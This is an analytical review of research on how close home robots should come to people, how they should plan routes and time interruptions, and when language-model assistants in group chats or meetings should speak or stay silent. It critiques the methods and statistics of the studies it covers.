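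People who let the robot come closer didn't necessarily want it to act without their control. In the fifth week, five of the 12 said the task with the cups was the most comfortable when they could stop the robot, but only one said so when they couldn't. In the first week, the figures were five and four. Koay and colleagues suggest that as people get used to a robot, they may want more assurance that they can step in.

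The seven participants in the group's 2011 study were less typical. Most were in their late fifties to early seventies, closer in age to the people who might first need a robot's help at home. About once a week for up to six weeks, the robot drove towards them and stopped 60 cm away, and they used a remote control to move it forwards or backwards until they were satisfied with the distance.

In this study, most of the change came between the first and second sessions, mainly among people who had first met the robot in a small kitchen. One of them reduced the distance from 68 cm to 52 cm, then kept it between 53 and 57 cm. Another person, who had started in the living room, kept the robot at about 30 cm throughout. In Koay and colleagues' study, there was no change between the first and second weeks. Both studies are too small to establish how fast people adapt.

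In the fifth week the robot misbehaved, and participants said it seemed "a bit faulty", approached at an angle or wandered back and forth. People usually walked a little closer to the robot than they let it come to them. In the kitchen the difference grew from 3 cm in the fourth week to 8 cm in the fifth, then shrank to 1 cm in the sixth. The researchers think people may trust a robot less after a malfunction and keep it farther away without realising it. That is plausible, but only five people were still taking part that week, and the change wasn't statistically reliable.

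People may let a robot come closer for reasons other than growing comfort. One man's preferred distance fell from 60 cm to 29 cm over four weeks. He explained that the robot's sensors had been reacting to his hand, so he had started lifting it out of the way to let the robot come closer. He and another participant later dropped out because they found the procedure boring. If bored people leave, those who remain may be the ones who like robots most.

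### Other robots and other places

All the Hertfordshire experiments described so far used PeopleBots, and most of the participants came from one university. Combining studies from many laboratories should better show how widely their findings apply. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) did this for personal space around robots in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate experiments. They had to get some of the data by email and estimate some from the figures and text of the original papers. Those estimates may be too rough to show differences of a few centimetres.

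Researchers have also paid little attention to the setting, so Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues, in *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work*, designed an experiment to test whether room size and working memory load affect how close people let a robot come. Both would matter at home, where a person may be doing sums in a narrow kitchen. The 2011 Hertfordshire study shows that what people say about distance can be a poor guide to what they do. Participants gave firm reasons for wanting the robot closer or farther away in the kitchen than in the living room, but their measured distances in the two rooms usually differed by only a few centimetres.

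The rule about avoiding the front is also less general than it first seemed. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (Krenn, Gross and colleagues, 2021) cites a later study by Koay and others in which people preferred a robot to approach from the front, especially at close distances. It also describes an experiment with a robot built on a two-wheeled Segway. Distance alone had no effect on how safe people felt, but a fast approach made them feel slightly unsafe, and some moved out of the way.

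A robot's speed and distance may need to be set together, and the right distance may depend on the object it is carrying. Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues (2025) had 48 people adjust a robot's speed and stopping distance as it handed them objects that varied in how dangerous they seemed. This is closer to the choice a kitchen robot would face when passing someone a spoon and then a knife.

Krenn and colleagues showed their robot, an industrial arm on a mobile base, at an arts festival in Austria in 2020. They told visitors that the robot would try to stay an arm's length away, and asked them to keep their heads clear of it. The researchers were secretly controlling the arm. Most visitors who tried it came much closer than instructed, some within the intimate zone. They held their hands under the gripper or put their faces near the camera to see what the robot would do. People who only watched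 stayed well back.

These visitors had come to play with new technology and could step away whenever they liked, so their behaviour is weak evidence about whether someone reading on a sofa would welcome a robot arm at the same distance. But it does give designers a reason to make robots safe at distances people have been told to avoid.

*Come Closer* (Moujahid, Robb and colleagues, 2023) studied a robot receptionist, a less playful setting. It recorded how near 120 visitors to a British robotics centre came to Charlie, a talking robot that stayed in one place beside a check-in screen. Charlie acted as an "extrovert" with half of the visitors, using a louder, higher and faster voice and chattier wording, and as an "introvert" with the other half. The table gives the average of the visitors' shortest distances from Charlie.

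| What the visitor did | Introvert robot | Extrovert robot |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to it | 61 cm | 119 cm |
| Stood and looked at it | 64 cm | 101 cm |
| Walked past | 178 cm | 179 cm |

Under Hall's zones, a visitor and a receptionist would stand at least 1.2 m apart to talk, since they aren't friends. Visitors who talked to Charlie, the robot receptionist, stood between 41 cm and 1.47 m away. Moujahid and colleagues conclude that Hall's zones for people don't apply to robots, and they propose new ones for stationary robots.

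The researchers also interpret the shorter distances as a sign that people felt more comfortable with the introvert. But its voice was quieter, so people may have stepped closer to hear it. Visitors who checked in also had to stand where they could reach the screen. Charlie's sensors couldn't detect people who were very close, so the shortest distances may have been smaller than recorded. A home robot that speaks too softly could therefore be more intrusive, if people have to get up to hear it.

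The effect of a robot's size is less obvious. Lehmann and colleagues placed a NAO, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, on a platform that raised its head to a little below the person's. If people scaled Hall's zones down to the robot's height, its personal zone would run from 16 to 42 cm. Participants stopped 48 cm away on average, just inside the personal zone of a full-sized human. However, they had walked up to read instructions printed on the robot's chest, so the size of the lettering may have influenced where they stopped.

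The NAO also leaned back when people came too close. Most people understood this as a reaction to their closeness, but many found it unfriendly. A robot that backs away to give someone room could also seem unfriendly.

Hall's zones still have some support. Camara and Fox (2022) extended a mathematical model of pedestrians and self-driving cars that links distance to trust. Their version reproduces the sizes of Hall's zones to within 1% and also fits several experiments with robots. But published versions of the zones differ by far more than 1%, as the two figures for the edge of the personal zone show, so the close match depends on which version is used. Fitting distances already measured is also easier than predicting how people will respond to a new robot.

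### Reading comfort from the eyes

Newer robots look much more human than a PeopleBot with metal arms. *SensHRPS* (Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) studied Ameca, which is 187 cm tall and has a silicone face that moves. Nineteen people aged 22 to 35 sat on a high chair and chatted with it about hobbies, travel and films, while a language model generated its replies. They talked for three minutes at each of four distances and then rated their comfort out of 10.

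| Distance | Average comfort |
|---|---|
| 2 m | 8.3 |
| 1.5 m | 7.7 |
| 1 m | 7.7 |
| 0.5 m | 7.6 |

Comfort varied reliably with distance overall, but no two distances differed reliably from each other. People were almost as comfortable at half a metre as at a metre and a half. But everyone started at 2 m and moved closer between conversations, so the effect of distance can't be separated from the effect of time. People may have been getting used to the robot, which would hide some discomfort, or getting tired of the conversation, which would exaggerate it. Ameca also stayed in place while the seated person moved, and being half a metre from a stationary robot may feel quite different from watching a tall one walk up.

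Kushina and colleagues wanted to know whether a robot could detect discomfort without asking. People wore glasses that tracked their eyes, and the researchers trained several programs to tell ratings of at least 8 from lower ones. They tested each program on people whose data hadn't been used to train it. The best program, a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, was right 67% of the time. It relied most on how small the person's pupils became.

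This is less impressive than it sounds. The reported scores imply that 49 of the 76 test cases belonged to the same class, so a program that always chose that class would have been right 64% of the time. It would also have scored 0.78 on F1, the study's main measure, which balances missed cases against false detections, compared with 0.73 for the decision tree.

Results were better in an earlier experiment on conversations between people, where a transformer, the type of network behind language models, reached an F1 score of 0.87. A transformer scored only 0.57 with Ameca, while the decision tree did better with Ameca than it had with people. Kushina and colleagues think simple rules work better for a more varied group. The experiments had only 10 and 19 people, so chance could also explain why a different program did best in each.

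Pupils respond to things other than comfort. They widen with mental effort, as in the interruption experiments, and shrink in bright light and when people look at something near. The researchers kept the lighting constant, but a home robot couldn't do that when someone opens the curtains. Most people wouldn't want to wear tracking glasses at home. Cameras might replace the glasses, but they would have to track people's eyes closely, which raises privacy problems.

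A robot could instead let people move it back with a word or a button, as the older participants in Hertfordshire did, and remember the distance. People would have to correct it once or twice, but it wouldn't need to guess their feelings from their pupils. Visitors would need the same control, since the distance that suits the robot's owner may be much too close for them.

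## How can a home robot keep out of people's way?

Even a robot that remembers how close each person lets it come has to plan a route across the room. Ordinary path-planning software searches for a short route that doesn't hit anything, and treats a person much like a table. The route may pass just behind someone's chair, or keep so close to a wall that the robot startles someone when it comes round the corner.

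Sisbot, Alami and Siméon, of the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse, built a planner that takes people's comfort into account. Dautenhahn and colleagues describe it in their paper on the remote-control experiments. The planner divides the floor into small squares and chooses a path in four steps:

1. **Closeness.** Squares near a person cost more. The costs favour an approach from the side, as people in the experiments did, and they depend on the job, since a robot has to come close to hand something over.
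2. **Visibility.** A square costs more if the person would have to turn their head to see the robot there, and less if they would only have to move their eyes. This cost fades as the robot gets farther away.
3. **Hidden zones.** If a bookcase stands between the robot and the person, the planner drops the closeness cost behind it. It adds a different cost that is highest near the person, so that the robot doesn't suddenly emerge right beside them.
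4. **Path.** The planner combines these costs, rules out squares with obstacles in them, and searches for the path with the lowest total.

In this invented example, the robot is carrying towels past someone reading in an armchair. Each square it crosses adds a penalty of 1, plus any penalties for being close to the person or out of their sight.

| Route | Cost of each square | Total |
|---|---|---|
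| Behind the chair | 1, 6, 10, 6, 1 | 24 |
| Across the room, in front of the chair | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 15 |

The square directly behind the reader has a penalty of 1 for crossing it, 4 for closeness and 5 for being out of sight, so the robot takes the longer route, which is in full view.

If the robot considered only distance, the route behind the chair would have a penalty of just 13 and the robot would take it, even though people are uncomfortable when a robot passes behind them. Dautenhahn and colleagues would give visibility less weight when a job is urgent. With visibility at a tenth of its usual weight, the penalty for that route would be 14.1, and the robot would go behind the chair.

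Dautenhahn and colleagues show paths that the planner computed but had not yet tested how people felt about the paths. *A Human Aware Mobile Robot Motion Planner*, a fuller account of the approach, adds that paths should be "legible", meaning that people can tell where the robot is going.

### Where to stop when someone is watching television

If the person in the armchair were watching television, the longer route might take the robot in front of the screen. The planner's costs depend on where people are and which way they face, but not on what they are doing. *Initial Design, Implementation and Technical Evaluation of a Context-Aware Proxemics Planner* (Koay, Syrdal and colleagues, 2017) describes a planner that used a person's activity to choose where a robot should stop. The robot worked in the University of Hertfordshire's experimental home, where more than 50 sensors helped identify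 what the resident was doing.

The planner normally considers 21 places around the person, in seven directions at each of three distances, and leaves out the space directly behind them. The robot stops 1.5 m away to give a spoken reminder and 70 cm away to hand something over. It can come within 40 cm of someone who is used to robots, but stays 1.5 m away from someone who isn't. The planner ranks the places by the person's preferences and removes any that the robot can't reach or that are in another room. If something unexpected blocks the best place, the robot tries the next one.

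A resident can override this ranking for particular activities or rooms. For example, they may want the robot in front of them when they talk to it, but beside the sofa when they watch television. Koay and colleagues add that blocking the screen may be acceptable if the robot has an urgent message, such as that a visitor is at the door. If the person is in a kitchen too small for the robot, it goes to the nearest place it can reach, such as the entrance.

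Koay and colleagues ran 120 trials with an actor playing the resident, and the robot reached the actor every time. Thirty times it couldn't get to its first-choice stopping place, and in 24 of those cases it reached its second choice. The software therefore works, but nobody rated how comfortable they felt, so the trials don't show whether people would like where the robot stops. The researchers also noticed that the same setting left the robot farther away when it stopped in front of a person than at their side. They suggest replacing the circles of stopping places with ovals.

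### Passing in a hallway

A robot has much less choice of route in a hallway. Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt, in *Evaluation of Passing Distance for Social Robots*, studied how far it should move aside. Ten people each walked down a corridor 2.5 m wide towards a PeopleBot driving at 0.6 m a second. The robot began to steer to its right when the person was 6 m away, and returned to its path only after passing them. At normal walking speeds, this gave people about two to four seconds to see what it was doing.

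The robot aimed to leave a gap of 20, 30 or 40 cm, and each person tried each gap twice. The 40 cm gap scored highest for comfort, averaging 4.25 out of 5, but there were too few people for the comparison to be statistically conclusive. Pacchierotti and colleagues had expected people to want the robot outside their intimate zone. All three gaps were smaller than the 45 cm usually given for that zone, so the experiment couldn't test that expectation directly.

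A wide gap also had drawbacks. Some people thought the robot turned more than it needed to, and fast walkers found the manoeuvre slow. One man felt the robot paid him too much attention. But when the robot aimed for a smaller gap, it drove straight past some people who had already left enough room, and they felt ignored. Pacchierotti and colleagues concluded that a robot should always signal that it has noticed someone, even if there is plenty of space.

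Always moving to the right caused problems too. Three people walked on the left, as if they were going to an office on that side, and had to change course when the robot moved the same way.

Lauckner, Kobiela and Manzey (2014), in *'Hey robot, please step back!'*, measured the smallest gap that people would accept. The engineering company Bosch employed two of the three authors and supported the research as part of its work on a hospital delivery robot. In a mock hallway, 35 people used a gamepad to start and stop a box-shaped robot about a metre tall. When it drove straight at them, they stopped it just before they began to feel uncomfortable, at an average distance of 77 cm. When it drove past, they stood as close to its path as they comfortably could, which left an average gap of 40 cm. Driving the robot at 0.8 rather than 0.6 m a second made no reliable difference.

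A robot shouldn't use these averages as its limits, because about half of people would want more room. The sideways gap had a standard deviation of 12.5 cm. If preferences follow a bell curve, the robot would have to leave about 60 cm to satisfy 95% of people. People might also want more space from a robot they weren't controlling.

Many homes don't have enough space for a robot to pass a person with a 40 cm gap. With a robot 46 cm wide, like Bosch's, and a person about 50 cm wide, that takes almost 1.4 m in total. In a hallway one metre wide, the robot would do better to wait in a doorway or back into a room until the person has gone by.

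### Adjusting to the person

A robot can start with average distances when it meets someone new. *Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues, proposes a way for the robot to adjust from there without asking. When two people talk, they automatically change their distance and eye contact to avoid discomfort. The robot similarly tries small changes in its behaviour, including its distance, and uses the person's body movements and gaze as feedback. If the person shifts about less and looks away less after the robot moves back a little, the robot keeps the larger distance.

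A robot that backs away when people fidget saves them from having to correct it aloud. But people also fidget when they are bored or their chair is uncomfortable, so the robot might back away for no good reason.

A robot also has to react when someone walks into its path during a job. Many new robots use a large AI model to plan the work and a separate program to control their movements. While that program runs, the planning model may not detect that a person has appeared. *Tripwire* (2026) describes a system in which the planning model sets its own alarms. If it classifies someone nearby as not in the way, the robot carries on, with an alarm set to go off if the person comes closer. If it has the robot wait, it sets an alarm for when the person leaves.

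In a matched comparison, this system halved contact with people when used with the best of the control programs. It also raised the share of tasks completed with a person present from 31.0% to 38.7%, still far below the 73.2% that the robots completed when nobody disturbed them.

### Deciding whether to approach

Before it plans a path, a robot should decide whether to go to the person at all. Banerjee, Silva and Chernova (2018), in *Robot Classification of Human Interruptibility and a Study of Its Effects*, point out that this depends on how urgent the matter is as well as on how interruptible the person is. They rate interruptibility on a scale:

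| Rating | The person's state |
|---|---|
| 4 | Free, and aware of the robot |
| 3 | Free, but unaware of the robot |
| 2 | Busy, but the robot may interrupt if necessary |
| 1 | Very busy, and the robot should not interrupt |
| 0 | Unknown, because the robot can't see or hear enough |

A robot that gets a 0 can look for a better view or try someone else. In the laundry example, a half-open door and low voices might justify no more than a 0.

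*Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (Banerjee, Silva and colleagues, 2018) tested a simpler system that judged only whether people were busy or free. In a mock factory, 42 people built structures out of wooden blocks. During breaks they could sit on a couch, read or use their phones. A robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with its own building task, stopping first at a lookout point. For a third of the people, it waited there for a random time. For another third, a program used the person's posture, gaze and nearby objects to judge when they were free. For the rest, a human operator made that judgement by watching through the robot's camera.

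| | Random | Program | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait when the person was building | 17 s | 46 s | 176 s |
| Average wait when the person was on a break | 19 s | 10 s | 3 s |
| Share of interruptions that came during building | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Typical delay before a person who was building began to help | 48 s | 21 s | 12 s |
| Typical rating for good timing and consideration, from 2 to 10 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

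People completed about the same number of tasks in all three groups, partly because they could ignore the robot when they were busy. Better timing mainly reduced the time the robot spent waiting for help and improved people's opinion of it. *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) also found that people considered an interrupting robot less helpful, although their performance fell only slightly. Similarly, the email writers worked faster but under more stress.

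The program still made nearly a third of its interruptions while people were building. Banerjee and colleagues also trained it on people doing the same tasks in the same room, so it might do worse in a home. Even the human operators disagreed about good timing. One never interrupted anyone during building, while the other liked to approach just as people were finishing and sometimes came too early.

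The operators' long waits might not suit a home either. The operators kept the robot at its lookout point for almost three minutes on average while people were building. A robot that stood in the doorway for that long could disturb a private conversation, so it should probably leave and come back later.

### Following people or standing back

Some people don't want a robot to keep its distance. In *When Should Robots Intervene?* (Hriscu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), 32 people played a nurse choosing food, drinks and pills for a patient in a mock hospital. Each person did the task once with each of two versions of the same robot. One version followed them around, offered help when they moved or turned, and asked them to look at it when they spoke. The other stood back unless they asked it to come or seemed likely to need help.

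People rated the robot that followed them as more intrusive than the one that stood back (2.9 against 1.9 out of 5). But their preferences were almost evenly split, with 14 preferring the robot that followed, 15 the one that stood back, and three having no preference. Those who liked being followed said the robot was good company in an unfamiliar place. With the robot that stood back, people reported feeling less supported and more isolated, and they took longer on the task (342 seconds against 303).

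The version that followed people averaged 28 messages and the other averaged 26, so the amount of talking probably explains little of the difference in intrusiveness. Following people around and asking for their attention seem more likely causes.

None of these people worked in a hospital, and they had to ask the robot for a code to finish the task. Someone making tea in their own kitchen needs much less support, so they may have less reason to want a robot close by. Both versions stayed in the room, so the experiment can't show when people would want a robot to leave. Residents could decide that themselves with a setting like the one for television in Koay and colleagues' planner. For example, they could have the robot wait in the laundry room whenever they have guests.

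### Helping before anyone asks

Some recent household robots try to predict what people will need, so they must choose whether to help now or wait. *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes a robot that observes a household's routines, then predicts what a person is doing and which of their usual objects for that activity they will need.

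The robot in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) helps someone at a desk by bringing things they may need and putting away things they have finished with. Its instructions explicitly allow it to do nothing for the moment, and forbid it to move anything the person is holding or touching. That rule no longer applies when the person puts down a cup of tea between sips, so the robot has to judge whether they have finished.

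*Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) measured how well AI models time their help in 60 cases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was off by an average of 4.1 seconds for warnings, 11.1 seconds for starting an interaction and 12.6 seconds for guidance. These averages don't distinguish help that came too early from help that came too late. An error of 12 seconds may not matter when a robot reminds someone to take their phone, as long as they are still in the house. But a warning about a hot pan may be useless if it comes four seconds late.

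In one of the paper's demonstrations, a person slumps onto a sofa, and the robot approaches and stays nearby. This could help someone who is ill but annoy someone who has just come home from work. The robot could reduce the risk of annoying the person by stopping at a distance, asking one short question, and leaving if they say they are fine.

Robots that predict well can still create more work than they save. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) tested robots that learned the routines of residents in simulated homes and tried to move objects before the residents did. Two earlier methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, had predicted well when tested against fixed records of what people did. Such records can't show how people react to a robot's mistakes, so Patel and Chernova had a language model play the residents, who could accept a move, undo it or put the object somewhere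 else.

The table shows results as percentages of the moves residents would have made without a robot. "Net moves saved" means the moves the robot spared them minus the extra moves they made to undo its mistakes. "Disrupted moves" are those in which residents had to fetch an object from where the robot had wrongly put it.

| Robot | Net moves saved | Disrupted moves |
|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% |
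| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| A language model without a special method | −174.5% | 62.1% |
| GAP, Patel and Chernova's method | 17.7% | 11.7% |
| A robot that knew the residents' future moves | 44.4% | 8.2% |

For every 100 moves that residents would have made on their own, STREAK added about 160. Its mistakes made the home look less like the one it had learned from, so its predictions got worse. Even a robot that knew the future saved fewer than half of the moves, because people often move several things in quick succession and leave it no time to help.

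GAP acts only when its confidence passes a threshold. It also learns how early people accept help and which of its placements they keep. If someone undoes a move, GAP avoids repeating it for a while. Its moves were right 62% of the time when it helped with something the resident was already doing, but 53% when it prepared for a later activity. A household that dislikes mistakes could therefore reasonably tell such a robot not to get out the bowls until someone has started making breakfast.

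The simulation leaves out much of what bothers people about robots. A language model simulated the residents, and most moves carried the same penalty whether someone was resting or rushing out of the door. Patel and Chernova say a robot should learn, among other things, how much it disturbs people by getting in their way, but their scores don't include this, so a robot would lose no points for driving back and forth in front of the television.

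A robot could avoid some of this disturbance by working while people are out. Patel and Chernova write that developers are building home robots, including commercial humanoids, to do laundry, tidying and cooking while people are out or busy. A robot that tidies an empty house can't block anyone's path, but its owners may later have to search for a cereal bowl it put away.

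## Can language-model assistants tell when to stay silent?

An assistant in a group chat can get in the way by speaking at the wrong time. Suppose some friends are planning a trip, and the assistant knows what the hotels cost. If it posts the prices while they are choosing dates, it distracts them, and if it waits until they have booked a hotel, the prices are useless. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find the right moment in between.

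The PITCH test uses 35 real text chats in which 89 people, in groups of two to four, planned a trip or event or discussed a research topic for 15 to 25 minutes. Afterwards, the participants reread their chat and wrote factual messages that would have helped, using a search tool and an AI drafting tool if they wanted. They wrote 384 messages, such as a note on trains from Boston to New York.

Each member of the group then chose the ideal turn for each message (a turn is one person's contribution to the chat) and the earliest and latest acceptable turns, or said that the message should not appear at all. They could change their answers after seeing everyone else's, but kept 85% of the ideal turns they revisited.

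Wang and colleagues gave the models these finished messages instead of letting them write their own, so only the timing varied. An assistant that has to find information, write it up and choose a moment can fail at any of these steps, and people may dislike a well-timed message because it is dull or wrong. The researchers also used a language model to remove phrases such as "as you mentioned earlier", which would have revealed where a message belonged.

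This design tests when to speak much more than whether to speak. Participants had written messages they thought would be useful, and only 44 of their 1,091 judgments (4%) were that a message should never appear.

### Deciding live and with hindsight

Wang and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them both with and without extended reasoning. In the live version, the model saw the chat one turn at a time and decided after each turn whether to post the message, which it couldn't take back. In a second version, the model saw five more turns before deciding and could then insert the message at an earlier point. In a third, the model read the whole chat and picked a turn for the message. People recruited online, who had not been in the chats, also did the live version.

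| Who chose the turn | Matched someone's ideal turn | Acceptable to at least one member |
|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, with five turns of lookahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, with the whole chat | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Lay people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

Models can therefore recognize a good moment once they know how the conversation went, but they are much worse at recognizing it as it happens. Lay people found the live task hard too. They did slightly better than the average model, but they placed at most 331 messages, so the difference could be chance. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, matched an ideal turn 32.8% of the time, well above the lay people, and the worst did so 6.2% of the time. The newest OpenAI model in the test was GPT-5.6, so assistants built on GPT-6 may do better.

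### Why models speak too early

In the live version, models posted 46.4% of messages before any member of the group would have found them acceptable, and only 1.0% after it was too late for everyone. Lay people were too early 39.7% of the time. On average, the models posted a message 27% of the way through a chat, while the participants would have placed it about halfway through.

The live task itself makes early mistakes likely, because every turn is another chance to post too soon and the first "yes" is final. A model with a 3% chance of wrongly posting at each turn would post too soon within 20 turns 46% of the time. The same applies to people, which may partly explain why the lay people were early so often.

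The five extra turns probably helped so little because they were too few. When models posted before the nearest ideal turn in the live version, they were about 15 turns early on average.

The models' reasoning suggests another cause. Wang and colleagues had a language model classify 4,349 explanations that 13 of the models gave for their live decisions. In 92.8% of them, the only reason given for posting was that the message was relevant. In 7.0%, the reason was that the moment was right, and 0.14% included waiting as an option. In the hotel example, a model that considered only relevance would post the prices as soon as anyone mentioned the trip. Deciding whether to wait requires comparing this moment with later ones, as in the deferral rules by Horvitz and others.

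The models' instructions gave the average chat length as about 60 turns, which suggested that there would be later opportunities to insert the message. But the models had to decide only whether to insert it now. Results could differ if they also had to consider whether a better moment might come, and Wang and colleagues leave testing this for future work.

An assistant can also wait too long. Fang, Zulfikar and colleagues (2025), in *The Goldilocks Time Window for Proactive Interventions in Wearable AI Systems*, discuss an assistant that reminds people of their health goals. A reminder does less good the closer someone's hand gets to the chocolate, but a much earlier one is more likely to be a false alarm. The paper proposes this idea without testing it. Mirai, one of their wearable assistants, follows a rule of thumb to speak when its wearer has been quiet for a while and it can't see anyone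 else talking. An assistant can use that rule to detect a pause, but not to predict that the group will get to hotels in ten minutes.

### How much the participants disagreed

No assistant could have satisfied everyone in PITCH, because all members of a group chose the same ideal turn for only 30% of messages. The earliest and latest choices were typically two turns apart, but at least 19 turns apart for one message in ten.

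People agreed more about which turns were acceptable than about which was ideal. For 77% of messages, at least one turn was acceptable to the whole group. One person's ideal turn matched another's 41% of the time and was acceptable to the other person 76% of the time. Before people saw each other's answers, these figures were 31% and 68%, so some of the agreement came from seeing those answers. The models' live choices matched a given member's ideal turn 12% of the time and were acceptable to that member 35% of the time.

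The participants mostly agreed on where a message should go when it answered a direct question, such as what a bus fare costs. They disagreed more when it could go in several places. For example, a suggestion about snacks would fit when the group first mentioned food or when it came back to the subject much later. An assistant that misses the first opportunity may still be able to make the suggestion later.

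Acceptable periods typically lasted six or seven turns, about a tenth of the chat. An assistant could reasonably aim for any turn in this period, since even the people in the conversation couldn't agree on the exact one. They were also judging with hindsight and might have done worse live.

### Combining need and acceptance

Several groups have built separate mechanisms for deciding when to speak. *PRISM*, which estimates the probabilities of need and of acceptance, makes an offer only if

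p(accept) ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + p(need) × cost of a miss)

This adapts the original threshold rule so that the agent can offer help at a lower chance of acceptance when the user is more likely to need it. Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 1 and a miss a penalty of 2. If the probability of need is 0.9, the threshold is 1 / 2.8, or about 0.36. If the probability of need is 0.2, the threshold is 1 / 1.4, or about 0.71. The agent should therefore make an offer with a 0.5 chance of acceptance in the first case but not in the second.

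The agent makes both estimates quickly. It reasons longer before deciding if the estimated chance of acceptance is within 0.1 of the threshold, which happens in about 11% of cases.

The researchers trained a small language model to work this way and tested it on 233 records of people programming, writing and going about daily life. About 23% of its offers were unwanted, compared with 50% for an earlier model trained for proactive help and 28% for DeepSeek-R1, the larger model it had learned from. It still made an offer in 99% of the cases that called for one.

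Estimating both need and the chance of acceptance seems to matter. When the gate used only the chance of acceptance, well over half of the offers were unwanted. The researchers attribute this to people often accepting suggestions that are useful but badly timed.

The gate also needs well-calibrated probabilities. In a model without the special training, a fixed threshold of 0.5 had an F1 score of 81%, compared with 70% for a threshold that varied with need.

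An error in the mathematics makes the results harder to interpret. One step of the derivation turns a fraction upside down, so the threshold rises with need instead of falling. In the example, the thresholds would become 0.64 and 0.29, and the agent would make the offer only to the person who probably didn't need it. According to an appendix, the code uses this inverted version by default, and the reported results came from it, at least for one summary measure. It is therefore unclear how much the scores reflect the rule above and how much they reflect the training.

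The other problem is that extra reasoning helped most when the model used it only near the threshold. F1 was 83% without it, 87% with it in every case and 88% with it only near the threshold. F1 fell to about 85% when the researchers made the range around the threshold slightly narrower or wider. With only 233 records, the 88% may be partly due to chance.

### Deciding without a language model

An assistant that watches all day has to decide very often whether to act. One desktop demonstration runs a language model every 15 seconds, even if it then stays silent. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* replaces that model with a much smaller one.

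The small model represents recent activity as a network that links each event to the files, programs and web pages involved. If someone opens the same spreadsheet five times, all five events link to one point, so the model doesn't have to work out from a written description that they involve the same file. For each new event, the model estimates the probability that the person needs help and ranks the files and pages the help should be about. A language model writes the suggestion only if the probability is at least 0.5.

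On a server, the small model took 11 milliseconds per event. Two language models that only had to answer yes or no took 40 and 79 milliseconds, and one that wrote a suggestion before deciding took almost four seconds. The small model also runs on an ordinary laptop, so a record of everything someone does on their computer could stay there, but the details the model passes on for writing a suggestion might still leave the laptop.

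It was also more accurate. Given one event that called for help and one that didn't, it scored the first higher 74% of the time, compared with 67% for the best of the fairly small language models in that comparison and 50% for guessing. It was worse at recognizing moments when any suggestion would be unwelcome, which it told apart from other moments 64% of the time.

Adding the small model improved the suggestions of all 14 language models in the study, by an average of 16.7 points on F1. The small model helped more by identifying what a suggestion should be about than by choosing when to make it. F1 fell by only 3.2 points when the researchers had the language models make a suggestion at every event but still gave them the ranked files and pages. It fell by 8.6 points when they replaced those files and pages with random ones.

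### Speaking only when something goes wrong

An agent could also stay silent by default and speak only when it detects certain kinds of problem. *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists eight ways group discussions break down. For example, people may keep repeating the same points, forget a budget they agreed on, or adopt a plan that nobody is responsible for. The agent checks for these breakdowns after each turn. If it finds none, or if the group is already dealing with the problem, it stays silent. Otherwise it posts one short message suited to the problem, such as a reminder of the budget.

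Yang and colleagues tested ProACT on 3,244 moments from software discussions, meetings and invented conversations. They labelled half the moments as right for silence and half as right for speaking. On the moments labelled for silence, GPT-5.4 replied every time without ProACT and 39% of the time with it.

That comparison overstates ProACT's advantage, because the plain version was only asked to write the next message. It shows the value of letting a model stay silent more than the value of the list of breakdowns. The reported figures imply that GPT-5.4 with ProACT stayed silent at about 28% of the moments labeled as times to speak. Overall, its decisions to speak or stay silent matched the labels about 66% of the time, while replying every time would have scored 50%.

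Jarvis, a voice assistant for meetings, applies a narrower rule. Oh, Hiraki and colleagues (2026), in *Jarvis*, give it a document that the group is discussing, and it speaks only when people misstate or can't remember something in that document. It works in four steps:

1. A language model checks each turn for a mistake or an unanswered question that the document can settle.
2. A second check looks for signs that someone in the group has already put it right.
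3. If the problem shows up in two turns and nobody has fixed it, Jarvis prepares an answer based on particular sentences in the document.
4. It waits for about two seconds of silence before it speaks, and stops if someone talks over it.

Oh and colleagues first tested this on scripted conversations about 180 research papers. Jarvis responded to 91% of unanswered questions and 77% of uncorrected mistakes. When the speakers answered a question or corrected a mistake themselves, it stayed silent 97% of the time. Without the waiting rule and the check for corrections, it interrupted before the speakers made 80% of their own corrections. So its restraint came mostly from these two steps around the language model.

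The scripts suited Jarvis because, whenever a mistake went uncorrected, the speakers repeated or accepted it over the next two turns. The researchers then tested it in 14 Zoom meetings with 23 people. Jarvis responded to 82% of questions, 70% of mistakes the researchers had planted and 68% of mistakes people made on their own. These figures exclude problems that people fixed first, and are slightly lower than those for the scripts. Of its 164 responses, one was wrong and 15 were partly wrong or incomplete.

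Jarvis has an easier task than the models in PITCH. It can check whether someone has misstated the number of people in a study without knowing where the conversation will go next, but the best moment to mention hotel prices depends on what people say later. Jarvis shows that an agent can time its messages well if designers limit what it may speak about, though the same limit would keep it silent about nearly everything a household assistant might help with.

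### A raised hand

In the Zoom meetings, Jarvis first spoke as soon as there was a pause. In the next part, it raised a hand on the screen and spoke only when someone said "Go ahead, agent". The raised hand is a negotiated interruption in McFarlane's sense, because the group decides when to deal with it.

Ten people preferred Jarvis to raise its hand, five preferred it to speak directly, and eight said it depended. On a five-point scale where 5 meant not at all intrusive, the average rating was 3.6 when Jarvis spoke directly and 4.7 when it raised its hand. But every group tried the two versions in the same order, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have rated the second one higher partly because they had got used to Jarvis.

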